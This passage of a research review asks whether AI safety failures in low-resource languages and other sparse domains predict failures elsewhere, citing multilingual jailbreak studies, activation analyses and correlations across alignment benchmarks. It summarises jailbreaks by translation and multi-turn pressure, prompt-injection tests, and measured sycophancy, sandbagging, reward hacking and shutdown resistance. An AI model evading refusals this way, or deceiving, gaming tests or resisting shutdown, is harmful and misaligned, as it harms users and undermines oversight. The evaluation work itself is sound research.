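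The choice of tests may also make lines seem more common than they are. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular tests do not change spurious features in ways that hurt a model. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on such features and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold.

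Other methods try to estimate a model's accuracy after a distribution shift without correct answers to compare with, for example from how confident the model is. They would suit languages in which developers have few speakers to check answers. But *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared these methods, found that most do well on artificial corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts.

### Equal scores, different models

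Two models with the same accuracy on familiar data often differ in accuracy on shifted data, so the relationship between the two accuracies doesn't follow a line exactly. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, attribute this to underspecification, which means that the same training data and method can produce many different models that perform equally well on familiar data. The model a developer gets can depend on chance.

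Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random parts of training. Average accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary photos, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated photos, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the two accuracies had followed a line with a slope of 1, the standard deviation would have stayed at about 0.1 points, so magnification of existing differences cannot explain the wider spread. Most of the differences on pixelated photos were new, and accuracy on ordinary photos did not reliably predict them.

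For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar kinds of examples. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on examples that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", which it does not.

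Across another 100 copies of BERT, D'Amour and colleagues also found mostly weak correlations between scores on different stress tests, which check a model on specially chosen inputs. The exceptions were pairs that tested the same weakness, such as two sets of sentences with spelling errors, whose scores had a correlation of 0.8. If alignment failures behave similarly, a failure in Swahili may predict one in a closely related language better than it predicts one in an unusual file format.

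Difficulty and unfamiliarity may be separate problems. *OODBench* (2026) compared nine models that handle both images and text, and found that the models that lost the most accuracy on difficult examples were not necessarily those that lost the most on unfamiliar ones. Nine models are too few to estimate precisely how the two losses are correlated.

These results are compatible with the nearly perfect lines in image classification because Miller and colleagues compared models with a wide range of accuracies, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with almost the same accuracy. Similarly, height is a good guide to weight among people of all ages, but not among adults of exactly the same height. A developer choosing between finished models that all refuse about 99% of harmful English requests is also comparing models with almost the same score, as D'Amour and colleagues did.

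Testing a sparse domain can reveal differences between models with similar average accuracy. In *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), two fake-news detectors had average accuracies of 91.58% and 91.63%, but in their weakest subjects they scored 86.96% and 89.66%. The lower score is useful to anyone who needs the detector for that subject, but it does not show that the same detector will later do worse in the others.

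Underspecification also makes it harder to interpret a failure that disappears. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to one trained model, not to the method that produced it. If a Swahili failure is gone in the next version, the developer may have fixed it, or a different random seed may have produced a model without it. Training several copies with different seeds would help distinguish these explanations, but few developers could afford this for their largest models.

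### Tests on language models

Language models show regular relations between domains when researchers measure loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct text a higher probability. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared losses on different datasets using more than 6,000 saved versions of models. They found that the losses generally follow

loss on Y ≈ K × (loss on X − E_X)^κ + E_Y

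E_X and E_Y are the lowest losses the model could reach on each dataset, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. Changing a model's size or how long it trained moved it along the curve, and even a very different internal design made little difference to the curve. But changing the pretraining data moved the whole curve.

A relation one developer measures between English and Swahili may therefore not hold for another developer's models, because their training data differ. This could help explain why Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo was among the safest models in English and the least safe in translation. However, their tests measured compliance with harmful requests, not loss.

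Loss can also be informative even when accuracy isn't. One model never did better than guessing on a set of difficult science questions, but its loss on them still followed the curve. Similarly, testers in a sparse domain might learn more from the probability a model assigns to a refusal than from counting its refusals.

A steady relation between losses does not guarantee one between scores on particular tasks. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that does unexpectedly well on one kind of shifted data also tends to do unexpectedly well on another. They trained language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At several points during training, they tested each model on familiar data and on seven shifted datasets.

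Researchers used each model's accuracy on familiar data to predict its score on each shifted dataset, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. They then measured how closely these differences on one dataset correlated with those on another.

One study found no consistent pattern in how scores on different datasets were correlated. Scores on two datasets could be strongly positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another, and the correlations did not get stronger in larger models. After training on one dataset, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on a closely related dataset but 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

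Boglioni and colleagues studied a single task, used at most 128 training examples and tested models no larger than 32 billion parameters. They also couldn't rule out that the models had already seen some of the test data in pretraining. Larger models with extensive safety training might behave more consistently. But on this evidence, a developer who wants to use one sparse domain to predict another would have to measure the relation between the two in its own models, and check it again after changing the training data.

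## What do failures in low-resource languages show?

Researchers have measured alignment failures in low-resource languages more thoroughly than in any other data-sparse domain. Many of them sort languages into tiers by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that developers use for pretraining. A high-resource language makes up more than 1% of the collection, a medium-resource language between 0.1% and 1%, and a low-resource language less than 0.1%. These tiers are only a rough guide to how much of a model's pretraining data is in a given language, because developers rarely publish the mix of languages they train on. The tiers don't indicate how much of the model's safety training data is in that language.

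### The first measurements

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into low-resource languages. According to Marx and Dunaiski in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (2026), translation alone produced harmful answers about as often as far more complex methods did.

For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages. The researchers gave the requests to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo at the time, and to GPT-4.

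| Languages | Unsafe answers, ChatGPT | Unsafe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.9% | 10.2% |

The pattern fits mismatched generalization, since both models understood the lower-resource languages well enough to give harmful answers in them. But the rates behind each tier's average varied widely. ChatGPT's rate was 28.3% in Bengali and only 7.9% in Swahili, the same as in Vietnamese, a high-resource language. In Thai, a medium-resource language, it was 18.1%.

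The English results could not have shown which model was safer in other languages. ChatGPT gave two unsafe answers in English and GPT-4 gave three, but GPT-4 was clearly safer in the low-resource languages.

ChatGPT's failures in different languages overlapped only partly. For 44.8% of the requests, it gave an unsafe answer in at least one language. If it had failed on the same requests in every language, that figure would have been about 28%, the rate in Bengali. If failures in each language had been independent, it would have been about 63%. A request that got an unsafe answer in one language was therefore more likely than average to get one in another, but many requests got unsafe answers in only some languages.

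Deng and colleagues also tested whether a lack of safety data caused the failures. They fine-tuned ChatGPT on 500 examples in ten languages, 30% of which dealt with unsafe requests, and its average rate of unsafe answers outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. But as they raised the share of safety examples from none to all, the model's accuracy on two general tests fell from 46.7% to 35.3%.

Training in some languages did not reliably help in others, as we would expect if the failures came from local gaps in training. SeaLLM-v2, a small model built for Southeast Asian languages, gave unsafe answers to 4.4% of requests in Thai, a lower rate than ChatGPT or GPT-4. In Swahili, which its developers had not targeted, the rate was 30.5%, and another 64% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent.

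### Does translation alone still produce failures?

By 2026, translation alone rarely got a harmful answer from the commercial models tested. Marx and Dunaiski put 47 of Deng and colleagues' requests to seven models that are no longer current, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They used English and four African languages (Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu). Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model did best in English, but the differences between languages could be due to chance, because with so few requests a single answer shifts a rate by about two percentage points.

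Marx and Dunaiski contrast these results with a rate of 83.5% for ChatGPT in Swahili in 2023. Deng and colleagues measured that rate in a separate test, which added an English instruction intended to override the model's safety training. With translation alone, the rate was 7.9%. Most of the apparent fall therefore comes from comparing two different tests.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) allows a fairer comparison because it used all 315 requests. The GPT models it tested were small versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini, and gave unsafe answers to between 4.2% and 6.6% of requests across ten languages. GPT-4 had averaged 6.0% outside English in 2023. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and models of different sizes, but it suggests that the rate of unsafe answers to these requests did not fall dramatically.

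There may have been more progress on harder requests. In 2023, Deng and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on 15 requests from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, and its rate of unsafe answers was about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones.

Long conversations caused far more failures than translation did, and they caused failures in English too. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 conversations in which people had gradually led a model to a harmful answer. In English, between 52.7% and 83.6% of the conversations produced harmful answers, depending on the model. In Swahili, between 41.8% and 70.9% did, and in isiXhosa and isiZulu the rate was no higher than 58.2% for any model.

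Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu to poor machine translation, which often led to irrelevant or garbled replies. When native speakers held the conversations themselves, the average success rate rose by 12 percentage points in isiXhosa and 13 in isiZulu. But it also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation, so much of the gain may have come from people adapting to what the model wrote.

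A developer who tested these models only with short requests in Swahili would have found few failures and had no reason to expect most long conversations of this kind to succeed in English.

### When English is the least safe language

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from five developers, most of them at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each of the ten languages, producing about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged whether the responses were safe, and agreed with two human evaluators on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300.

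English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Configurations of the same model tend to behave alike, so counting models is more informative. Six of the 16 models were least safe in English.

The gap was largest in Grok. Across its models, 22.0% of answers were unsafe in English, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the scarcer languages, which could make the models seem safe, explains little of the difference. Only about 2% of Grok's answers in those three languages showed such a failure, and correcting for this changed each rate by less than a percentage point.

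DeepSeek gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time overall, so the differences between its languages matter less in practice. The choice of requests also affects which models are least safe in English. On a second collection of requests, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. Eight of these were GPT configurations, up from none on the first collection, and there were eight fewer Grok configurations. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation of how the models' internal workings produce the reversal.

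So developers cannot assume that a model will be at least as safe in English as in Swahili. A team that treated Grok's Swahili failure rate as the worst case would have underestimated its English failure rate by about a third.

### Small open models still show a steep decline

In small open models, the usual decline in refusals of harmful requests from high-resource to low-resource languages remains large. Aziz and colleagues tested three such models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Nearly four fifths of the decline came between medium-resource and low-resource languages.

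| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Harmful requests refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |

The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they still distinguished harmless requests from harmful ones. Larger models may behave differently.

Sycophancy follows a similar pattern. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* covers six open models in 38 languages. For each prompt, the researchers wrote one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the model assigned a higher probability to the agreeing reply, after adjusting for length. The study doesn't use Common Crawl's cut-offs to define its tiers, and its scarcest tier holds languages such as Khmer and Lao, which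 are almost absent from post-training data.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Rates near 50% may partly reflect capability failure, since a model that could not understand the prompt might choose each reply about half the time.

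Sarvam-M's developers built it with Indian languages in mind, and many of the study's low-resource languages are Indian. The model was no more sycophantic in the low-resource tier than in high-resource languages, but its sycophancy rate almost tripled in the languages its developers had not covered. As with SeaLLM-v2, targeted work seems to have fixed the failure only where developers applied it.

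Resource tier alone accounted for 32% to 72% of the variation in sycophancy across languages, depending on the model. Adding language family and script raised this to 61% to 91%, though with only 38 languages, any added categories would have produced some of that increase. The researchers attribute much of the effect to how models split text into pieces. A word in an uncommon script may become many short fragments, and in general-purpose models such as Mistral, languages with more fragments per word had higher sycophancy rates. Those languages also tend to have less training data, so the correlation does not show whether the fragmentation or the lack of data matters.

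### Do models miss the harm, or fail to act on it?

Researchers disagree about why models answer harmful requests in low-resource languages. The models may fail to detect the harm, or they may detect it and still not refuse. Only the second explanation would suggest a weakness that might also appear in English.

Aziz and colleagues measured how strongly a model's internal activity indicates harm. For each request x, they recorded a long list of numbers, h(x), from a layer in the middle of the network. They averaged these lists over harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, subtracted the average for harmless requests, and scaled the result to length one. This gave a direction, v, that points from harmless to harmful. Each request then has a harmfulness score:

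s(x) = h(x) · v

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The direction tracks harm and also affects behaviour. When the researchers removed it from the network's activity, refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages fell to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

The test of whether the score still worked in other languages used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including several in which the model rarely refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages tended to score lower than those in high-resource ones.

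Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model usually refuses when the score exceeds 5. In English, harmful requests average 8 and harmless ones average 1. In Yoruba, the averages are 4 and 0. The score still separates the two kinds of request in Yoruba, but most harmful ones score below 5, so the model answers them.

If a shifted score were the only problem, adjusting the threshold for each language should fix it. Aziz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. They added the harm direction to the model's activity when the classifier labelled a request harmful, and removed it when the classifier labelled the request harmless. Across the low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%.

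The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% of them occurred because the classifier had labelled a harmful request harmless, so a better classifier might catch them. In Qwen, 68% occurred after the classifier had correctly labelled the request and the researchers had added the harm direction, so those failures must involve something beyond a shifted threshold.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from work on Twi, Amharic, Hausa and Swahili. They calculated an English direction, r_en, by subtracting the average activity for safe English prompts from the average for harmful ones. They did the same in each African language to get r_L, and measured how much of the English direction it retained:

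retained share = (r_L · r_en) ÷ (r_en · r_en) × 100%

A value of 100% means that harmful prompts in the language move the model's activity along the English direction as far as harmful English prompts do. Zero means no movement along that direction, and a negative value means movement the opposite way. For literal translations, the results at one middle layer were:

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
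|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Prompts that native speakers had rewritten to suit local culture gave broadly similar results. Oppong and colleagues conclude that safety training in English does not reliably transfer to these languages in the models' internal representations.

Some of this is compatible with what Aziz and colleagues found. Even when the retained share is small, scores can separate harmful requests from harmless ones if they vary little within each group. For instance, if the two groups' average scores are 10 units apart in English and 0.8 units apart in Twi, the retained share is 8%. If Twi scores typically vary by only 0.4 units around their averages, a harmful Twi request will score higher than a harmless one about 92% of the time, but the harmful request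 would fall far short of a threshold set for English.

The negative values are harder to reconcile. They mean that harmful prompts scored lower on average than safe ones, whereas Aziz and colleagues found the opposite in Swahili and Amharic, including in a Qwen 2.5 model. Any of several differences in method could contribute to this conflict. The two groups used different prompts and sometimes different layers, and one derived its direction from English alone while the other pooled ten languages.

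Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational, and note that the models break Amharic into so many fragments that this may distort the measurements. They also suggest that models can represent the relevant concepts without connecting them to refusal, which is close to Aziz and colleagues' view. In one case, Mistral answered a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much of the English harm signal carries over to these languages.

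The answer may depend on how scarce a language's data is. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) trained classifiers to detect harm from the internal activity of three small models in 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by scarcity. In the first three tiers, the classifiers' AUC was at least 0.85, even in languages where the models often complied with harmful requests. In Yoruba and Zulu, both in the scarcest tier, AUC fell close to chance in the later layers of all three models. Aziz and colleagues could still detect harm in Yoruba at a middle layer, so the information may be present partway through the network and fade before the model produces its answer.

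On this account, a failure in a moderately low-resource language, where the harm signal is present but too weak, is more informative about English than a failure in one of the lowest-resource languages, where the signal has disappeared and the failure may be specific to that language. None of these studies tested this by weakening a model step by step and checking which languages failed first.

### A model that separates the language from the request

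A refusal rate mixes several causes together. A model may fail in Swahili because it is unsafe everywhere, because Swahili is difficult for every model, or because one request happens to be especially hard to recognise in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues separate these with an item response model, a tool that exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the students are AI models and the questions are harmful requests. The chance that model j responds safely to request i in language L is

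P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability: σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). It gives 50% at zero, about 88% at 2 and about 95% at 3.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_j | How safe the AI model is overall |
| δ_jL | How much safer or less safe that AI model is in this language |
| β_i | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ_L | The difficulty that the language adds to every request |
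| τ_iL | The extra difficulty of this request in this language |
| α_i | How sharply the request separates safer AI models from less safe ones |

The first bracket is the AI model's ability and the second is the difficulty it faces. English is the baseline for the other languages, so its δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition.

In an invented example, α is 2, θ is 1 and β is −0.5. In English, the result is 2 × (1 + 0.5) = 3, which gives a 95% chance of a safe response. In Swahili, the model is slightly weaker (δ = −0.2) and the language adds some difficulty (γ = 0.3), so the result falls to 2 × (0.8 + 0.2) = 2 and the chance to 88%. If the request is also unusually hard in Swahili (τ = 1), the result falls to zero and the chance to 50%.

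The data alone cannot determine every term, because raising γ by 1 for Swahili and lowering τ by 1 for every Swahili request would leave every prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests that behaved similarly across languages and kept their τ close to zero. For the rest, they used a statistical method that pulls τ toward zero unless the data strongly support a larger value.

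The extra difficulty of a request exceeded the general effect of the language for 44% of requests in Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Language and type of harm together accounted for only 8.2% of the variation in τ, so most of the variation was specific to individual requests. A developer who tries a few dozen requests in Swahili could easily miss the ones that cause problems.

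Some of these difficulties came from faults in the test. Among the 50 largest values of τ, native speakers found six severe mistranslations that changed the meaning of the request. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation overall, but a developer who sees one surprising failure in a low-resource language should check the translation before concluding anything about the model.

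Zhang and colleagues then hid part of the data and tested how well the item response model predicted it. They measured this by AUC, the chance that the model assigns a randomly chosen safe response a higher probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one.

| Hidden data | Full item response model | Without τ | Best simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the responses | 0.940 | 0.888 | 0.896 |
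| All responses in one language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.701 |
| All responses from one developer's models | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |

Including τ made no difference because a language's γ, δ and τ can't be estimated when all its data are missing. The predictions instead used how safe each AI model is and how hard each request is, both estimated from the other nine languages. They still reached an average AUC of 0.875, with individual languages ranging from 0.765 to 0.910. Requests that cause failures in nine languages therefore tend to cause them in a tenth.

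This forecasts which responses will be unsafe but gives little information about how many. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a new language could have a much higher failure rate than the others without lowering the score. A developer would still need to test in the new language to estimate that rate.

A simpler method might also do just as well. In the hidden-language test, the best simple average was each AI model's overall safety rate, which ignores differences between requests. Zhang and colleagues did not report a comparison with each request's average safety across the other languages. When they hid one developer's models, a simple average for each request in each language scored higher than the item response model (0.863 versus 0.834). Models from different developers evidently fail on many of the same requests in the same languages.

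### Other scarce languages, English and later models

Failures in one low-resource language are most useful for predicting failures in another. Aziz and colleagues also adjusted their harm classifier using one low-resource language and tested it on the others. They scored it by F1, which accounts for both missed harmful requests and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. In Gemma, the average F1 was 0.912 in the language used for the adjustment and 0.908 in the others. It fell from 0.843 to 0.792 in Qwen and from 0.804 to 0.628 in Llama. Low-resource languages therefore seem to share much of the problem in Gemma, but less of it in Llama.

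Repairs appear to carry over to other languages less well than failures do. Sarvam-M and SeaLLM-v2 did well in the languages their developers had targeted and badly in others. A failure in Khmer is a good reason to test Lao, but a model that does well in Hindi after extra Hindi training still needs testing in Khmer.

The link with English is weaker and differs between developers. Grok's models had high failure rates in both English and Swahili, so a tester who saw the Swahili results would have been right to worry about English. But this link largely reflects the difference between one developer and the rest. In 2023, ChatGPT failed on more than a quarter of requests in Bengali and almost none in English.

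None of these studies ran the same test on successive versions of a model, so the evidence about later models is indirect. OpenAI's models allow a rough comparison over three years. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were less safe in low-resource languages than in English in 2023. On the same requests, the newer GPT models were often still least safe in Swahili or Javanese, so the failure mostly remained in low-resource languages. The eight GPT configurations that were least safe in English on the second collection are a possible exception, but no one had run that collection on the earlier models in these studies.

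Grok's results in low-resource languages gave no warning of its later failures in English. In Marx and Dunaiski's test of short requests, Grok-3-mini gave harmful answers less than 10% of the time in all four African languages, and even less often in English. Zhang and colleagues found that newer Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English, and to 35.4% when they answered without reasoning first. Both studies drew on the same collection of requests, but Marx and Dunaiski used only the 47 that machine translation preserved best. The two teams also judged the answers differently, and Grok-3-mini is not necessarily a direct predecessor of the newer models. These differences may explain part of the rise in English.

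## Do models that fail one alignment test tend to fail others?

Grok's models failed often in both English and Swahili, so one weakness may cause both failures. Researchers can look for shared weaknesses by giving many models many tests. If flattery, deception and help with crime have a common cause, models that do badly on tests for one should do badly on tests for the others. Several groups tried this in 2026, and their results range from a strong link to none.

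These studies can show that failures occur together, but not that one comes before another. Hardly any of the tests cover data-sparse domains. Still, if alignment failures in well-covered domains were unrelated to each other, there would be less reason to expect a failure in Swahili to predict other kinds of misbehaviour.

### How researchers look for a common cause

A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means one tends to rise as the other falls. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's uses only the models' rank order.

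Thirty-seven tests produce 666 pairs, so researchers summarise the correlations with principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. It finds the weighted total of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, this first component accounts for

share = [1 + (k − 1) × r] ÷ k

With 37 tests, the first component's share of the variance is about 3% if the tests are unrelated, 51% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and 100% if every pair has a correlation of 1. Random scores also produce a sizeable first component when there are few models, so researchers compare the real result with results from random or shuffled scores.

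A large first component could reflect a general tendency to misbehave, but it could also reflect the models' capability, the effort their developers put into safety training, or the habits of whoever scored the answers.

### Conflicting results

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as lying, exploiting a user's emotions and resisting shutdown. Many scenarios put the model under growing pressure over several turns. In one, a user with a loss-making business plan claims more and more experience to get the model to drop its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the answers on a scale of 1 to 5.

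Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and 95% of the correlations were positive. The first component accounted for 60.2% of the variation in scores. If the scores were random, its share would exceed about 14% only 5% of the time.

Self-preservation was the exception. Its correlation with the first component was −0.11, which is compatible with no relation in a sample of 24 models. Some other behaviours correlated weakly because nearly every model passed, which left little variation in the scores. On sandbagging, for example, which means deliberately underperforming in a test, the average score was 4.83 out of 5.

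Capability explains part of the pattern. In the 19 models with a score on a separate capability index, that score had a correlation of 0.72 with the first component. If capability affects each behaviour only through this component, it contributes 0.54 × 0.72², or 0.28, to a typical correlation. Removing it leaves

(0.54 − 0.28) ÷ (1 − 0.28) ≈ 0.36

This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the behaviours would still be related among equally capable models.

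Researchers at OpenAI found a much weaker link. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, compared 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment tests with a variety of formats. The average Spearman correlation was 0.107. That is small, but shuffled scores usually gave between −0.019 and 0.029, so chance is an unlikely explanation. After the researchers removed the effect of capability, the average fell to 0.063. (They also found that rewarding good behaviour only in health conversations improved behaviour elsewhere, but that concerns how behaviour spreads within a model.)

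The first component accounted for 28.2% of the variation. If all 33 tests had correlated equally at 0.107, it would have accounted for about 13%. Part of the difference comes from the small number of models, since the first component still accounted for 15% to 21% when the scores were shuffled. The rest suggests some tests form closely related groups. Two tests of whether a model admits it lacks the information to answer were strongly correlated, and so were two tests of sycophancy. But two tests of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, were not strongly correlated.

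In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four tests for agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. They found no agreement between the tests' results. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent put hostile instructions in material the agent reads, such as emails. ODCV-Bench gives the agent a performance target that it can reach by breaking rules. The table shows unsafe results for five of the models.

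| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench but tied for the least safe on AgentDojo.

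Li and colleagues measured agreement between the tests with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every test ranks the models in the same order. They got 0.10, which isn't a sign of even slight agreement, because random rankings on four tests give 0.25 on average.

InjecAgent, one of the four tests, contributes very little to W, because W covers only the 11 models with complete results and ten of them tied at zero on that test. For the same 11 models, the published scores on the other three tests give Spearman correlations of about 0.3 between AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, −0.3 between AgentHarm and AgentDojo, and −0.6 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench. The positive correlation falls almost to zero without Grok 4.20, so much of the apparent link comes from one developer's unusual model, as in the language studies.

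### How often would the worst models be the same?

If two tests are unrelated, a model in the worst quarter on one has a 25% chance of being in the worst quarter on the other. If scores on both tests follow bell curves, that chance rises to about 30% with a correlation of 0.107 and about 50% with a correlation of 0.54.

| Correlation between tests | Chance of being in the worst quarter on the other test | Lift |
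|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1.0 |
| 0.107 | 29% | 1.2 |
| 0.54 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 100% | 4.0 |

In a group of 24 models, the worst quarter is six models. If the correlation between two tests is 0.54, three of the six worst models on one test would also be among the six worst on the other, compared with one or two by chance. If the correlation is 0.107, the overlap would be hard to tell from chance.

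These are averages, and correlations between particular pairs of tests vary widely, from −0.26 to 0.94 in Petrova and Burden's data. The worst quarter is also relative to the group, so a model in it could still rarely fail if the whole group is very safe.

Combining tests improves prediction. Jagadeesh and colleagues left out one test at a time and used the first component of the other 32 to predict how the models would rank on it. The average correlation between prediction and result was 0.288, or a chance of about 38% in the table. After they removed the effect of capability, it was 0.165, or about 32%. A developer would therefore probably learn more from combining results across many data-sparse domains than from a single one, though the gain is modest.

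### One developer or many

The 24 models in Petrova and Burden's study differed widely. Average scores ranged from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Models available only through their developers' services scored 0.65 points higher on average than those anyone can download. The 13 OpenAI models came from one company over a fairly short period, so their safety training was probably more similar than that of the 24 models.

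As with the image classifiers, correlations can be much weaker among similar models. Suppose that 54% of the variation in each test comes from a common factor and 46% is specific to the test, which gives a correlation of 0.54. In a more similar group of models, the common factor might vary only a third as much. Its variance would then be a ninth as large, or 0.06, while the specific part stayed at 0.46. The new correlation would be

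0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.46) ≈ 0.12

That is close to OpenAI's figure, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. But nobody has measured whether the common factor varies a third as much among OpenAI's models.

A customer choosing between developers can use the higher correlation. If a model from an unfamiliar company fails an honesty test, the company may have invested little in safety training of any kind, so the customer has reason to expect other failures. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their common factor could arise simply because developers apply similar training to many behaviours.

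A developer monitoring its own models already knows how much it invests, but it needs to know whether a version that gets worse on one test also gets worse on others. OpenAI's 0.107 is the more relevant figure for this, though it only partly reflects changes from one version to the next because it compares models of different sizes and types, such as GPT-5 nano and versions built for coding.

### The judge and the format of the test

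Using the same judge for every test can inflate the correlations between scores. For example, a model's style could affect an AI judge's scores for honesty, privacy and safety. Psychologists call this kind of bias in people the halo effect, as when a teacher who likes a pupil's essay also gives the pupil high marks for effort and handwriting.

Petrova and Burden's checks provide some evidence for and against this. Claude's scores correlated at 0.84 with human raters' scores on 50 scenarios, and at 0.77 and 0.72 with GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3 Pro's on about 450 transcripts. Claude did not noticeably favour other Claude models. But it rarely agreed with the human raters about which specific faults a response contained (an F1 score of 0.11 out of 1). It may therefore have judged overall quality well without clearly separating one kind of failure from another. Assigning a different judge to each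 behaviour would show how much of the 0.54 comes from this.

In a larger audit, the format of a test mattered more than its subject. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and excluded eight that barely separated the models or ranked them unreliably. Scores on tests of general abilities such as reasoning and knowledge correlated with one another, but scores on safety tests meant to measure the same thing often did not. Correlations between pairs of refusal tests, or between pairs of bias tests, were frequently near zero or negative.

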